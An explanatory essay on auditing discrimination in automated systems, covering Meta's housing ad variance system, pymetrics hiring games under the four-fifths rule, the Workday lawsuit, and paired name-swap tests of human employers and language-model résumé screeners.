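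Suppose that 1,000 men and 1,000 women fit an ad's targeting choices, and that in the past month each man saw 40 ads and each woman 60. The eligible ratio is 60,000 ÷ 100,000, or 60%, for women and 40% for men. If Meta shows the new ad 1,000 times, 450 of them to women, the delivery ratios are 45% and 55%. The variance is then:

½ × (|0.60 − 0.45| + |0.40 − 0.55|) = 0.15, or 15%

If each person counted equally, the eligible ratios would be 50% and the variance only 5%. Whether this ad meets a 10% limit therefore depends on whether Meta counts people or impressions. Counting past impressions is a reasonable way to allow for who is online, since people who use Facebook more have more chances to see an ad. But it also gives less weight to people who rarely use Facebook when Meta decides whether access to housing ads is fair.

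Meta's system measures the variance repeatedly while an ad runs, then raises or lowers the bid for particular viewers to bring the ratios closer together. It estimates race from surnames and postcodes, which introduces the kinds of error found in studies of tax audits. The software that adjusts the bids receives the latest variance and a numerical summary of the viewer's data, but not the viewer's race or gender.

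The parties also agreed on how many ads must stay within the limits. Meta proposed and pays the independent reviewer, Guidehouse. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) gives these May to August 2024 results for housing ads with more than 1,000 impressions.

| Variance | Required share of ads | Achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% or less | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% or less | 84.5% | 89.0% |
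| Estimated race, 10% or less | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% or less | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta passed every test, but Guidehouse calculated the results from totals that Meta supplied. The agreement makes compliance easier to check, but it doesn't settle whether its comparison population is the right one. Someone who thinks qualifications or interests should count could accept every figure in the table and still disagree about whether delivery was fair.

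### Testing Meta's system from outside

In their 2025 evaluation, Imana and colleagues used paired ads again to test the remedy. They ran two copies of each of six ads for products and services such as hair care, golf and university courses. They labelled only one copy as a housing ad, which switched Meta's system on. Each copy had a $20 budget and its own audience, so that the two would not compete. With three repetitions each for race and gender, this made 36 pairs.

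The system clearly changed who saw the ads. By the researchers' estimates, the racial variance was above 10% in all 18 comparisons without the system and below 10% in all 18 with it. The gender variance was already below 5% in 15 of the 18 comparisons without the system, so there was little to correct. However, the researchers could not see Meta's eligible ratios, so they estimated them by averaging the delivery ratios of the ads that the system had adjusted, which tends to make those ads look close to the target. The evidence that the audiences match the agreed population is therefore weaker than the evidence that the system makes different ads reach similar audiences.

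Matching the agreed population would not guarantee that more people saw the ads, because variance under the settlement is calculated from impressions. If the eligible ratio is 50%, an ad shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman has a variance of zero. Across the 36 pairs, switching on the system reduced the number of people reached by an average of 9.8% and raised the cost of reaching 1,000 people by 12.0%.

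A platform can also reduce a gap by showing an ad to fewer people in the favoured group without showing it to more people in the other, which researchers call levelling down. In four of six experiments with the hair-product ad, both groups saw it less when the system was on. Six experiments is a small sample, and the two copies of the ad may have faced different competition, but nothing in the settlement prevents levelling down.

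Another weakness of the coverage targets is that they count every ad equally, regardless of how many impressions it gets. In a sample of about 33,000 political ads, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of impressions. If impressions are similarly concentrated among housing ads, Meta could meet the 81% target for race while leaving most impressions unadjusted. The researchers do not show that Meta has done this, but they recommend separate targets for large and small advertisers.

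Higher costs seem avoidable. The researchers also split a $20 budget equally among four campaigns, for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. In the great majority of comparisons, this reached more people in each group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost per person. Employers could not easily copy the method, because Meta's *Special Ad Categories* rules forbid advertisers to choose a gender for job ads, but Meta could split the budget for them.

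The results were less encouraging for employment ads, to which Meta had extended the system voluntarily. When the researchers labelled the hair-product ad as housing, about 43 to 44% of its impressions went to Black users. The figure was 60 to 65% with no label and 55 to 60% with an employment or credit label. The test used only one product on three audiences, and none of the ads was for a real job, but it suggests that the system changed the delivery of job ads much less than that of housing ads, for which the settlement set binding targets.

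### Users whose gender the platform does not know

Meta leaves out impressions shown to people of unknown sex when it calculates the variance for sex. Guidehouse found that this and similar omissions were too small to affect whether Meta met its targets, but they could matter elsewhere. If 20% of an ad's impressions go to people of unknown sex and the rest are split equally between men and women, women's true share could be from 40% to 60%.

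Corpus and Koenecke (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, studied this problem with a US state agency that wanted its Google ads for a small-business website to reach men and women equally. Splitting the budget by gender would have excluded anyone whose gender Google could not infer, and earlier research suggests that these people are more likely to be poor or non-binary. Google does not let advertisers target them separately. Corpus and Koenecke therefore alternated between two arrangements, one with a campaign for women and another for men and unknown users, and the other with a campaign for men and another for women and unknown users.

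In the agency's original campaign to maximise clicks, men received 55.0% of the impressions with a known gender. They received 52.2% in the new campaigns that each targeted only one gender, and 54.7% in those that included users of unknown gender. Corpus and Koenecke describe including these users as a middle ground between cost and skew. It cost less than targeting one gender alone and made spending on men and women more equal. But the 99% confidence interval for the 54.7% figure (53.3% to 56.1%) includes the original 55.0%, so there is no clear evidence that including these users reduced the skew in who saw the ads.

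### After the settlement's term

When the parties agreed on the targets in January 2023, the Justice Department said that court oversight of Meta would last through 27 June 2026. That date has passed, and there appears to be no public announcement of an extension or of whether Meta still uses the system. The department's case page lists the reviewer's reports only up to December 2024. The end of the oversight term changes little for job ads, because the settlement never required Meta to adjust them. Meta's rules for job advertisers, updated in May 2026, still restrict targeting by age, gender and location, but in the 2021 experiment, delivery was skewed even when the advertiser had targeted men and women equally.

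In October 2026, a lawyer for the Dutch women's rights organisation Bureau Clara Wichmann said that the Netherlands' human rights institute had found sex discrimination in how Meta shows job ads, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*. The lawyer also said that the campaign group Global Witness had earlier paid to advertise real vacancies on Facebook with gender-neutral pictures and wording, and found that Facebook showed them selectively by gender.

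## A hiring vendor's games: comparing selection rates job by job

An employer has a list of the people who applied for a job, and if software screens the applications, the list also records whom the software recommended. An outside auditor of job advertisements has no such list. The employer's list does not show who could do the job, so the base rate is still unknown. People also disagree about whether the comparison population should be the applicants for each job or everyone a vendor's software has screened for any employer.

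*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied 4,197,168 applications that about 3.4 million people submitted to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. One vendor, pymetrics, screened them all. It supplied the data under an agreement that let it remove confidential company information but not edit or veto the findings.

### How the games become a recommendation

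Applicants play 12 or 16 online games designed to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and altruism. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 people who already do the job from random players in its database. The model gives each applicant a score from 0 to 1, and pymetrics recommends those who score above 0.5. On average, it recommends 58% of applicants.

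The researchers treat "do not recommend" as a rejection because a position attracted 2,404 applications on average, too many for anyone to read. This simplification is reasonable, but recruiters make the final decision, some clients see finer grades than "recommend" and "do not recommend", and the researchers could not see whom employers interviewed or hired.

### The four-fifths rule

Guidelines from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, give a rule of thumb for deciding which gaps deserve scrutiny. It uses the impact ratio:

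impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

A position shows adverse impact if the ratio is below 0.8 (four-fifths) and the difference is statistically significant. To test significance, the researchers calculated *Z* as Imana and colleagues did for job advertisements, with applicants in place of impressions, and required it to be at least 1.96.

Suppose a model recommends 35 of 60 white applicants (58%) and 6 of 15 Black applicants (40%). The impact ratio is 0.69, but *Z* is only 1.28, so the position does not count as showing adverse impact. With ten times as many applicants and the same rates, *Z* would be 4.0 and the position would count.

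### Pooled rates pass, but many positions fail

Researchers at pymetrics had earlier pooled applications to all positions and found no gap large enough to prompt scrutiny. Bommasani and colleagues got the same result when they pooled the data. They then tested each position separately, leaving out those where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race.

| | Asian | Black | Hispanic | White |
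|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled selection rate | 53.3% | 52.5% | 56.8% | 58.3% |
| Pooled impact ratio | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 1 |
| Positions tested | 883 | 772 | 748 | 877 |
| Positions with adverse impact | 47 (5.3%) | 82 (10.6%) | 6 (0.8%) | 4 (0.5%) |

The 82 positions with adverse impact against Black applicants received 26% of all applications from Black people. In those positions, pymetrics recommended Black applicants about 29 percentage points less often, on average, than the most-selected group. The 47 positions with adverse impact against Asian applicants received 15% of applications from Asian people.

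Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the researchers' own summary, explains how pooling can hide such gaps. Its example is a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. The pattern could look like this, with invented numbers.

| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
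| Warehouse job | 560 of 800 (70%) | 140 of 200 (70%) | 1 |
| Finance job | 60 of 200 (30%) | 400 of 800 (50%) | 0.6 for Black applicants |
| Both jobs | 620 of 1,000 (62%) | 540 of 1,000 (54%) | 0.87 for white applicants |

The model passes the four-fifths rule in the pooled figures and appears to favor Black applicants slightly, because most of them applied for the warehouse job, where it recommends a larger share of applicants. For the finance job alone, it fails the rule badly. Pooling can also create a gap that doesn't exist within any job. If the model recommended 40% of both groups for the finance job, the pooled rates would be 64% for Black applicants and 46% for white applicants, a ratio of 0.72.

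Bommasani and colleagues argue that pooling is an improper, or at least incomplete, reading of the guidelines, which regulators wrote to identify discrimination by a single employer. They are right that someone rejected for a finance job is not helped by the vendor's record with warehouse workers. The pooled rates show how often the vendor rejects each group overall, but they mix the models' decisions with people's choices about where to apply.

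*Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment. Pymetrics had tried to prevent such gaps by adjusting each model before use. Outside researchers funded by the company inspected seven models and confirmed that it had constrained them in training. One possible explanation for the later gaps is that the real applicants differed from the people in the training data.

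### Could chance explain the failures?

Anyone who tests hundreds of positions will find some statistically significant gaps by chance. Before any correction, 136 positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants. The researchers applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which aims to keep false alarms to an average of 5% of the positions it flags. This left 82 positions, of which about four would be false alarms at that rate.

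Comparing each group with the most-selected group makes false alarms more likely, because that group may rank first by chance. Suppose four groups of 100 applicants each have a true selection rate of 55%. The highest of the four observed rates will average about 60%, so a typical group's impact ratio will be about 0.92 even though the model treats everyone alike. The significance test does not correct for choosing the comparison group after seeing the results.

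Hispanic applicants submitted roughly 130,000 applications and Black applicants 155,000, so luck should affect the two groups to a similar extent. But only 6 of 748 positions showed adverse impact against Hispanic applicants, so luck is very unlikely to explain most of the 82.

The failures at the 82 positions are not independent, however, because Pymetrics used only 555 models for the 1,746 positions and reused an applicant's game results for up to 330 days. One faulty model could therefore produce several of the failures.

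### Applicants whose race is unknown

Race is missing for about 60% of applicants. Employers decide whether pymetrics may ask for it, so for some positions it is missing for every applicant. Those positions drop out of the analysis, which does not distort the results for the others. The 10.6% is therefore a share of the positions the researchers could test, and they expect the full data would show more positions with adverse impact.

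Individual refusals to report race are harder to deal with. Suppose a model recommends 500 of 1,000 Black applicants and 500 of 1,000 white applicants, and 400 people in each group report their race. If those 400 include 200 recommended white applicants but only 150 recommended Black applicants, the impact ratio will appear to be 0.75 when it is 1. Missing answers could equally hide a real gap. Applicants answered the question on an exit screen, so their impression of how well they had played may have affected whether they answered.

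The researchers had no applicant names and did not infer anyone's race from other information. This avoids the errors that complicated the tax audit studies, but it does not resolve the missing answers. The American rule may also not apply to every position, because only 16% of applicants listed the United States as their country and 54% listed no country.

### Were the applicants equally qualified?

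An auditor can calculate selection rates without knowing how anyone would have performed in the job, so the selective labels problem does not affect these rates. But selection rates alone cannot show whether equally qualified people had the same chance of being selected.

If half the applicants in each group could do the finance job, the selection rates of 30% and 50% show a total disparity, because Black applicants are, on average, 20 points less likely to be selected than white applicants with the same ability. If 30% of the Black applicants and 50% of the white applicants could do the job, the model might be recommending exactly the right people. As with the fraud tool, an auditor doesn't have to choose between these assumptions and can report that the model under-recommends Black applicants unless the share of them who are qualified is at most 0.6 times the share among white applicants.

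Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of applicants' quality, so they could not say which of these situations applied. They also did not know how well the models predicted success at work. A model trained to distinguish current staff from random players learns who resembles the staff, not who does the job well. If an employer has mostly hired people from similar backgrounds, some of that resemblance may be unrelated to the work. Being a current employee is therefore open to dispute as a label, just as arrests are for COMPAS.

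According to HR Dive, co-author Sarah Bana said that employers should ideally let a random subset of applicants through the first stage and see how they fare. This would work like the IRS's random audits and show how applicants the software rejects perform at later stages. Interviews would give only part of the answer, since interviewers can be biased too. To learn how these applicants perform at work, an employer would have to hire some of them.

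### Who has to prove what

American courts do not need to know every applicant's qualifications before a case can begin. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) describes how the courts divide the burden of proof into three steps in employment cases under Title VII. The plaintiff must first show a disparate impact, usually with statistics such as selection rates. The employer must then show business necessity. If it does, the plaintiff must prove that a less discriminatory alternative would have worked as well, without undue hardship to the employer.

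For the finance job, the ratio of 0.6 could be enough to start a case. The employer could object that the applicants are the wrong comparison population, as the cannery did in *Wards Cove*. Otherwise it would have to show that the games help identify people who can do the job. If nobody has good evidence either way, the employer loses at this step. If the employer has that evidence, the burden returns to the applicant, who will probably know much less about the model.

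The federal government has largely turned against this kind of liability. In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directed agencies to make enforcing it a low priority. The Justice Department rejected the EEOC's guidelines in a June 2026 opinion. Applicants can still sue, but they can expect less help from federal agencies in gathering data.

### Why a better alternative is hard to prove

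Researchers have found models that are about as accurate as COMPAS but have smaller racial gaps. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) explains why doing the same in a lawsuit is harder.

Laufer and colleagues show that group sizes and base rates limit how far a model can reduce a gap in selection rates without losing accuracy. Suppose that 60 of the 200 Black applicants for the finance job are qualified, and 400 of the 800 white ones. A perfect model would recommend those 460 people, with an impact ratio of 0.6. Raising the ratio to 0.8 would mean also recommending 20 unqualified Black applicants, an error rate of 2%. Closing the gap would mean recommending 40, an error rate of 4%. If the employer's current model is wrong about 10% of applicants, that last set of recommendations would be more accurate and have no gap. Real models are far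 from perfect, and the researchers find that a less discriminatory option exists in most reasonable situations. The difficulty is finding a rule that produces it from the information employers have about applicants.

The court also needs a way to compare the two models. It can calculate selection rates from the applications the employer has received, but not accuracy, because of selective labels. The employer may have older data with known outcomes, which it used to build the model. Laufer and colleagues prove that a useless rule can pass both tests if the court measures accuracy on the older data and disparity on the newer data. The rule selects exactly the people in the older data who turned out well, and everyone in the newer data. It is perfectly accurate on the first set and has no disparity on the second, but it gives no guidance about the next applicant.

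No court would accept such a rule, but an ordinary flexible model can have a milder version of the same fault if it memorises the cases used to build it. Developers normally check for this by testing a model on held-back data, but by the time of a trial, both sides may have seen all the data. Laufer and colleagues conclude that a court has to judge whether an alternative can reasonably be expected to work on new applicants, partly by asking whether it is more complicated than the original. The parties could also choose an alternative and then run it on applications that arrive afterwards. This would fairly test its selection rates, but not its accuracy.

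An employer or vendor can easily search for less discriminatory models. Laufer and colleagues prove that finding one with a given level of performance can be computationally intractable in the worst case. But when they randomly generated variants of ordinary models, some had smaller gaps on new data, sometimes with no loss in performance. An applicant may have neither the computing power nor the training data to do this, and companies often protect their models as trade secrets.

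Cen and colleagues propose a way for applicants to show that a less discriminatory alternative exists without building it. The applicant trains as few as seven small models, plots the best combinations of performance and fairness, and uses a formula to extrapolate to a model as large as the employer's. If the employer's model falls well short of the predicted limit, a less discriminatory alternative probably exists. The applicant would still need test data, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of the model's size and the amount of its training data. So far, they have tested the method only on synthetic data, so an employer would have good grounds to challenge it.

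The pymetrics researchers could not tell whether less discriminatory models were available for the positions they flagged. Their results could support the first step of a case, but they do not show that any employer broke the law.

### Audits required by law

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, requires annual bias audits of automated hiring tools. City guidance allows a vendor to give an auditor data from several employers, and Bommasani and colleagues say the guidance's worked example appears to merge all of that data. An audit that merged pymetrics' data this way would report an impact ratio of 0.90 for Black applicants and would not mention the 82 positions. The researchers recommend calculating the ratio for each position instead. In an interview published by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), Bana said that buyers tend to accept a claim that a product has been audited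 at face value.

Employers also have considerable discretion to decide whether the law applies to them. Violations can cost up to $1,500 a day, but a state comptroller's audit in December 2025 found problems with enforcement (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*). Since October 2026, Connecticut has instead barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

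The European Union's AI Act classes hiring systems as high-risk by default, which brings compliance duties for both vendors and employers. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027. Position-level ratios could help a European employer look for risks, but they would not establish whether it had complied with the Act, because the four-fifths rule is American.

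### Workday and the case for pooling

In the lawsuit against Workday, whose recruitment software many large companies use, the two sides' positions on pooling are reversed. The applicants want the court to consider thousands of jobs together, and Workday wants it to examine them separately.

Derek Mobley sued Workday in February 2023 after applying for more than 100 jobs through its platform and, he says, being rejected every time. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join his age discrimination claim. The judge treated the use of Workday's AI recommendations as a "unified policy" and held that, at that early stage, differences in applicants' qualifications did not prevent a joint case. More than 15,000 people have joined. In June 2026 the judge also refused to dismiss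 claims under California law, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*. Those claims give the applicants a route that does not depend on federal law.

In September 2026 the applicants asked to widen their class claims to include race, sex and disability. Workday denies wrongdoing and opposed the request in November. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that a court would have to judge responsibility job by job, because two different companies built the three features at issue, each customer decides whether and how to use them, and recruiters choose whom to reject. Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the 15,000 people.

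Workday adds that applicants described the same rejections and silence whether or not the employer had switched on a disputed feature (112 employers had, and nearly 500 had not). This is weak evidence that the features had no effect, because people who join such a lawsuit have mostly been rejected. Comparing selection rates for all applicants at the two sets of employers would be more informative, though the employers might differ in other ways.

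Workday's objection to pooling is reasonable, since different jobs may use different features and attract different people. But testing each job separately can make discrimination impossible to detect when each job has few applicants. An auditor can avoid both problems by measuring the gap within each job and then combining the gaps. Suppose 20 jobs each match the earlier example, with 35 of 60 white applicants and 6 of 15 Black applicants recommended. No single job has a statistically significant gap, but the 20 gaps combined give a *Z* of about 5.7, and the calculation never compares people who applied for different jobs.

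Testing the age claim this way would require applicants' ages. Workday says that the data it handed over do not include them and that the applicants' expert therefore did not analyse age. The judge is due to hear both sides on 9 March 2027.

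## Language models screening résumés: changing only the name

Records of real applicants, such as those pymetrics supplied, show whom the software recommended but not who could have done the job. A paired test avoids this problem by using invented applicants. The researcher writes the résumés and can make the two groups equally qualified, so nobody needs to estimate a base rate.

Researchers used this method on human employers long before they used it on software. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements for sales, clerical and similar jobs in Boston and Chicago. They usually sent each employer two strong résumés and two weaker ones. In each pair, they randomly gave one résumé a name common among Black Americans and rare among white ones, such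 as Lakisha Washington, and the other a name like Emily Walsh. Applicants with white-sounding names received about one callback for every 10 résumés, and applicants with Black-sounding names received about one for every 15. A white-sounding name raised the callback rate as much as eight more years of experience did.

Kline, Rose and Walters sent 83,643 applications to 108 large companies for *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022). Employers contacted about 25% of the applicants with white names and 23% of those with Black names. Most companies received hundreds of applications, so the researchers could also compare companies. The fifth of companies with the largest gaps accounted for nearly half of the contacts Black applicants lost. The researchers concluded that 23 companies discriminated against Black applicants, and expected no more than about one of the 23 to have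 been wrongly identified.

### Why the applicant pool does not matter

Suppose an employer ranks every résumé by quality and calls back everyone above some threshold, ignoring race. Bertrand and Mullainathan point out that the fictitious Black and white applicants should then do equally well, because assigning names at random makes the two sets of résumés equally good on average. This holds regardless of how many real Black people applied or how well qualified they were. If one set does worse by more than chance would explain, the name must have affected the decision, and the gap is the name's direct effect.

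The experiment does not show why an employer treats the names differently, and the reason may depend on the applicant pool. Suppose an employer wants 20 of its 100 interviews to go to Black applicants, to match the local population, but receives 400 résumés from Black applicants and 600 from white ones. It will interview 5% of the Black applicants and 13% of the white ones, and a paired test will find a gap against Black names. Bertrand and Mullainathan thought this rule was an unlikely explanation for their results because the gap was similar in occupations where very different shares of jobseekers are Black. An employer with more Black applicants than its target requires should also be especially selective about the quality of their résumés, but quality made less difference for Black names than for white ones.

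A language model that assesses one résumé at a time has no pool of applicants to balance, so a quota is a less plausible explanation for a gap in its answers. A quota could still explain a gap in the final shortlist if the software around the model adjusts it.

### What a name signals

An employer who reads the name Latoya may infer that the applicant grew up poor. To check whether class explained their results, Bertrand and Mullainathan used birth records to compare the education of mothers who gave their children each name, and found little relationship between the mothers' education and the name's callback rate. If the names mainly suggested poverty, one might also expect a better address to help Black names more than white ones. Addresses in wealthier or better-educated neighbourhoods, which the researchers assigned at random, increased callbacks, but no more for Black names than for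 white ones.

Kline and colleagues compared first names within each race and sex, and could not rule out that the names in each group all had the same effect on callbacks. This is fairly good evidence that employers do not rank individual names by class. It is weaker evidence against the possibility that employers assume anyone with a distinctively Black name is poor, because that assumption would lower the callback rate for all those names together. Hispanic and Asian names add another difficulty because they may suggest that an applicant was born abroad.

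Some philosophers and legal scholars doubt that anyone could change race alone, even with a perfect signal of it. Phenomenal World's *Disparate Causes, pt. I* (2019) sets out an argument by the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann. On this view, race consists of social facts, including which schools people can attend and how institutions treat them. A researcher who holds all of these facts fixed removes most of race instead of isolating it. According to the essay, researchers compare Greg with Jamal and never Katie with Claire because of the history attached to the names, which an experiment that treats race as a surface trait cannot account for.

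This objection does not undermine the experimental result. Whatever race is, a rule that ignored it would treat two résumés that differ only in the name alike. The objection is stronger against the claim that the gap between names measures the full effect of race on hiring.

### Two people to compare with Clara

*Mutatis Mutandis* approaches the same dispute through the choice of comparator, the real or imagined person whose treatment is compared with the complainant's to test for discrimination. In an example from Alvarez and Ruggieri (2024), a university decides tenure solely by number of publications. It refuses Clara, a mother with 12 papers, and Mike, who also has 12, so comparing them gives her no case. But research suggests that motherhood reduces academics' output more than fatherhood does. If Clara would otherwise have published 18 papers, the right comparator may be Vincent, who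 has 18 and got tenure.

Mike is a *ceteris paribus* comparator, who differs from Clara only in group membership. Vincent is a *mutatis mutandis* comparator, who also differs in whatever group membership has affected. To construct a comparator like Vincent, an analyst needs a causal model of how the characteristics influence one another. The analyst uses Clara's record to estimate what is particular to her, changes the protected characteristic in the model, and recalculates everything that depends on that characteristic.

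The name swap in a paired test uses the first kind of comparator. It needs no causal model, so people who disagree about society can accept its result. The second kind reintroduces a disputed quantity. Suppose that tenure requires 16 papers and Clara has 12. If motherhood reduced her output by six papers, her comparator has 18 and succeeds, but if it reduced her output by three, the comparator has 15 and fails. Alvarez and Ruggieri do not argue that either comparator is always right. They accept Kohler-Hausmann's criticism of the usual comparison but, unlike her, think a better causal model can answer it.

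### Equal averages, unequal spread

*Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies* (Neumark, 2012) takes up a statistical objection that the economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman raised in 1993. A résumé leaves out much of what makes someone good at a job. Even if employers believe this unseen quality is the same on average in two groups, they may believe it varies more in one.

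Suppose unseen quality follows a bell curve with an average of zero in both groups, and a standard deviation of 1 in group A and 1.5 in group B. An applicant with a weak résumé can do the job only if their unseen quality is above 2. An applicant with a strong résumé can do it if theirs is above −1.

| | Weak résumé (threshold of 2) | Strong résumé (threshold of −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, standard deviation 1 | 2.3% can do the job | 84% can do the job |
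| Group B, standard deviation 1.5 | 9.1% can do the job | 75% can do the job |

An employer who calls back anyone with at least a 5% chance of being suitable will call B's weak applicants but not A's, while one who requires an 80% chance will call A's strong applicants but not B's. A researcher who sent only weak résumés would report discrimination against A, and one who sent only strong résumés would report it against B, even though the employers think equally well of both groups on average.

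Neumark's correction requires résumés of varying quality. In the example, A's cut-off is 2 standard deviations above the average for weak résumés and 1 below it for strong ones, a shift of 3. For B, the same thresholds divided by 1.5 are 1.33 above and 0.67 below, a shift of 2. An analyst can work out these cut-offs from the percentages in the table. If better credentials are worth the same in both groups, the different shifts must come from different spreads, so B's standard deviation is 3 ÷ 2 = 1.5 times A's. Multiplying B's cut-off of 1.33 by 1.5 gives 2, the same as A's, which leaves no difference in average quality.

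Neumark's correction depends on credentials being worth the same in both groups. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's study, stronger résumés raised callbacks by nearly 30% for white names but by less for Black names. Under Neumark's assumption, this weaker response suggests that employers see more variation among Black applicants. When callbacks are rare, more perceived variation raises a group's callbacks, so the measured gap would understate how much lower employers rate Black applicants on average. But employers may instead give Black applicants less credit for the same achievements, and under the correction that bias would wrongly be attributed to a belief about variation.

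The objection is therefore mainly about why employers respond to names and whether a result holds for other résumés. The name still changed the decision, which is disparate treatment whatever the employer believes about the two groups.

A language model could show the same pattern if it had learned from its training text to treat some names as a sign of greater uncertainty. An auditor can deal with this more directly than Neumark could, by submitting every name with résumés of every quality. If the model gives scores, the auditor can also calculate the gap at any threshold an employer might choose. The objection rules out testing a model with a few similar résumés and assuming the result applies to everyone.

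### Disadvantages already in the file

Suppose a model recommends 60% of applicants who have done an internship and 40% of those who have not, and ignores names. If 70% of white applicants and 50% of equally able Black applicants have done internships, it will recommend 54% of the white applicants and 50% of the Black applicants. Swapping the names will not change its recommendations, but there is still a total disparity of four points, all of which Bohren and colleagues would call systemic.

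They measure the direct and systemic parts with what they call an iterated audit. In one experiment, they used a language model to write recommendation letters from résumés that were identical except for a male or female name. The letters differed in tone and wording. Hiring managers then assessed three sets of applications.

| Set | Name | Letter written for |
|---|---|---|
| A | Male | A man |
| B | Female | A man |
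| C | Female | A woman |

Comparing A with B gives the direct effect of the name, B with C gives the effect of the letters, and A with C gives the total. The managers assigned 21% higher wages to set A than to set C. The difference between A and B was not statistically significant, so nearly all of the disparity seemed to come from the letters. A standard paired test, which compares only A and B, would have found no significant difference.

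In the other experiment, they sent applications to car-related businesses where Kline and colleagues had found large racial gaps. Among applicants with no work experience, white names received 13 percentage points more callbacks than Black names. The gap was 4 points among applicants with one previous job, and having that job raised callbacks by 10 points. Discrimination in a first job search can therefore leave Black applicants with less experience in the next one. Bohren and colleagues estimated that about half of the total disparity in the second search arose this way. This estimate is less certain than the callback gaps because it also depends on a survey of how often callbacks lead to jobs and on counts of local vacancies.

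### Fourteen models and a change of direction

In June 2026, Gao, Jiang and Yan published *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, which applies the paired test to 14 language models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They took about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and invented four pairs of candidates for each advertisement. The two candidates in a pair were identical except for their names. They told each model to act as a hiring manager and decide, yes or no, whether to give each candidate a phone interview. Each model assessed 24,024 pairs.

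The only model from 2023, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, favoured white names. It gave both candidates the same answer in 94% of the 24,024 pairs. In the rest, it chose only the white candidate 953 times and only the Black candidate 443 times, a gap of (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points. Every later model either favoured Black names or showed no clear gap.

| Model | Released | White callback rate minus Black rate |
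|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | −0.61 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | −3.01 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | November 2024 | −0.16 points (could be chance) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14 points (could be chance) |

Nine of the 13 later models favored Black names by a statistically significant margin, and seven still did after a correction for the number of models tested. Results for gender were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favored men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 later models tested for gender favored women, by up to 5.80 points.

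Gao and colleagues say GPT-3.5-turbo's racial gap is larger than the 1.6 points they report from Kline and colleagues' study of human employers. The published figure from that study is 2.1 points, so the two gaps are about the same size. Gao and colleagues also suggest that the reversal came from changes in how developers train models to behave after the initial training on text. This is plausible, but they compared finished models and did not vary the training. The audit included only one model from 2023, so it is much stronger evidence that recent models do not favour white names in this test than that 2023 models generally did. The two Llama models came out four months apart and their gaps differ by almost three points, so a model's release date is a poor guide to its bias.

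### Does the answer depend on the question?

An earlier benchmark, FairFund-Bench, tested how language models allocate charitable aid. The models favoured minority applicants when rating requests one at a time, but penalised some of these applicants when ranking requests side by side. If this happened in hiring too, an auditor could get either result by choosing the format. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, September 2026) tested this possibility.

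The study used 12 invented applications in each of three areas (hiring, lending and medical triage) and presented each application under 40 names, covering men and women with white, Black, Hispanic and Asian names. Five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, rated applications from 1 to 5, accepted or rejected them, and ranked them in groups of four. The study made 40,726 requests in all.

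The researchers planned 36 comparisons, which tested Black, Hispanic and Asian names against white ones, and women against men, in each area and format. None remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests. In hiring, Black names were rated 0.047 points higher than white names, about half the advantage reported in the charity benchmark. Acceptance rates differed by 0.2 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval ruled out a gap much larger than half a point.

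A null result is informative only if the test could have found a gap. To check whether theirs could, the researchers added artificial gaps to the triage rankings and tried to recover them.

| Planted gap | Estimated gap | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The test reliably detected the two larger gaps but could not distinguish the smaller ones from zero. Because the largest ranking gap in the charity benchmark was only 0.067 places, the researchers collected 12,000 more observations for hiring after seeing the first results, enough to rule out a gap of that size between Black and white names. They did not collect more for lending or triage, where a small ranking gap could still exist.

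One of their checks also shows how easily a paired test can go wrong. When they reworded the instructions, Black names seemed to score 0.32 points lower than white names, but a scheduling error had attached the Black names to weaker applications. Once the researchers compared names on the same applications, the effect of the new wording was −0.01 points.

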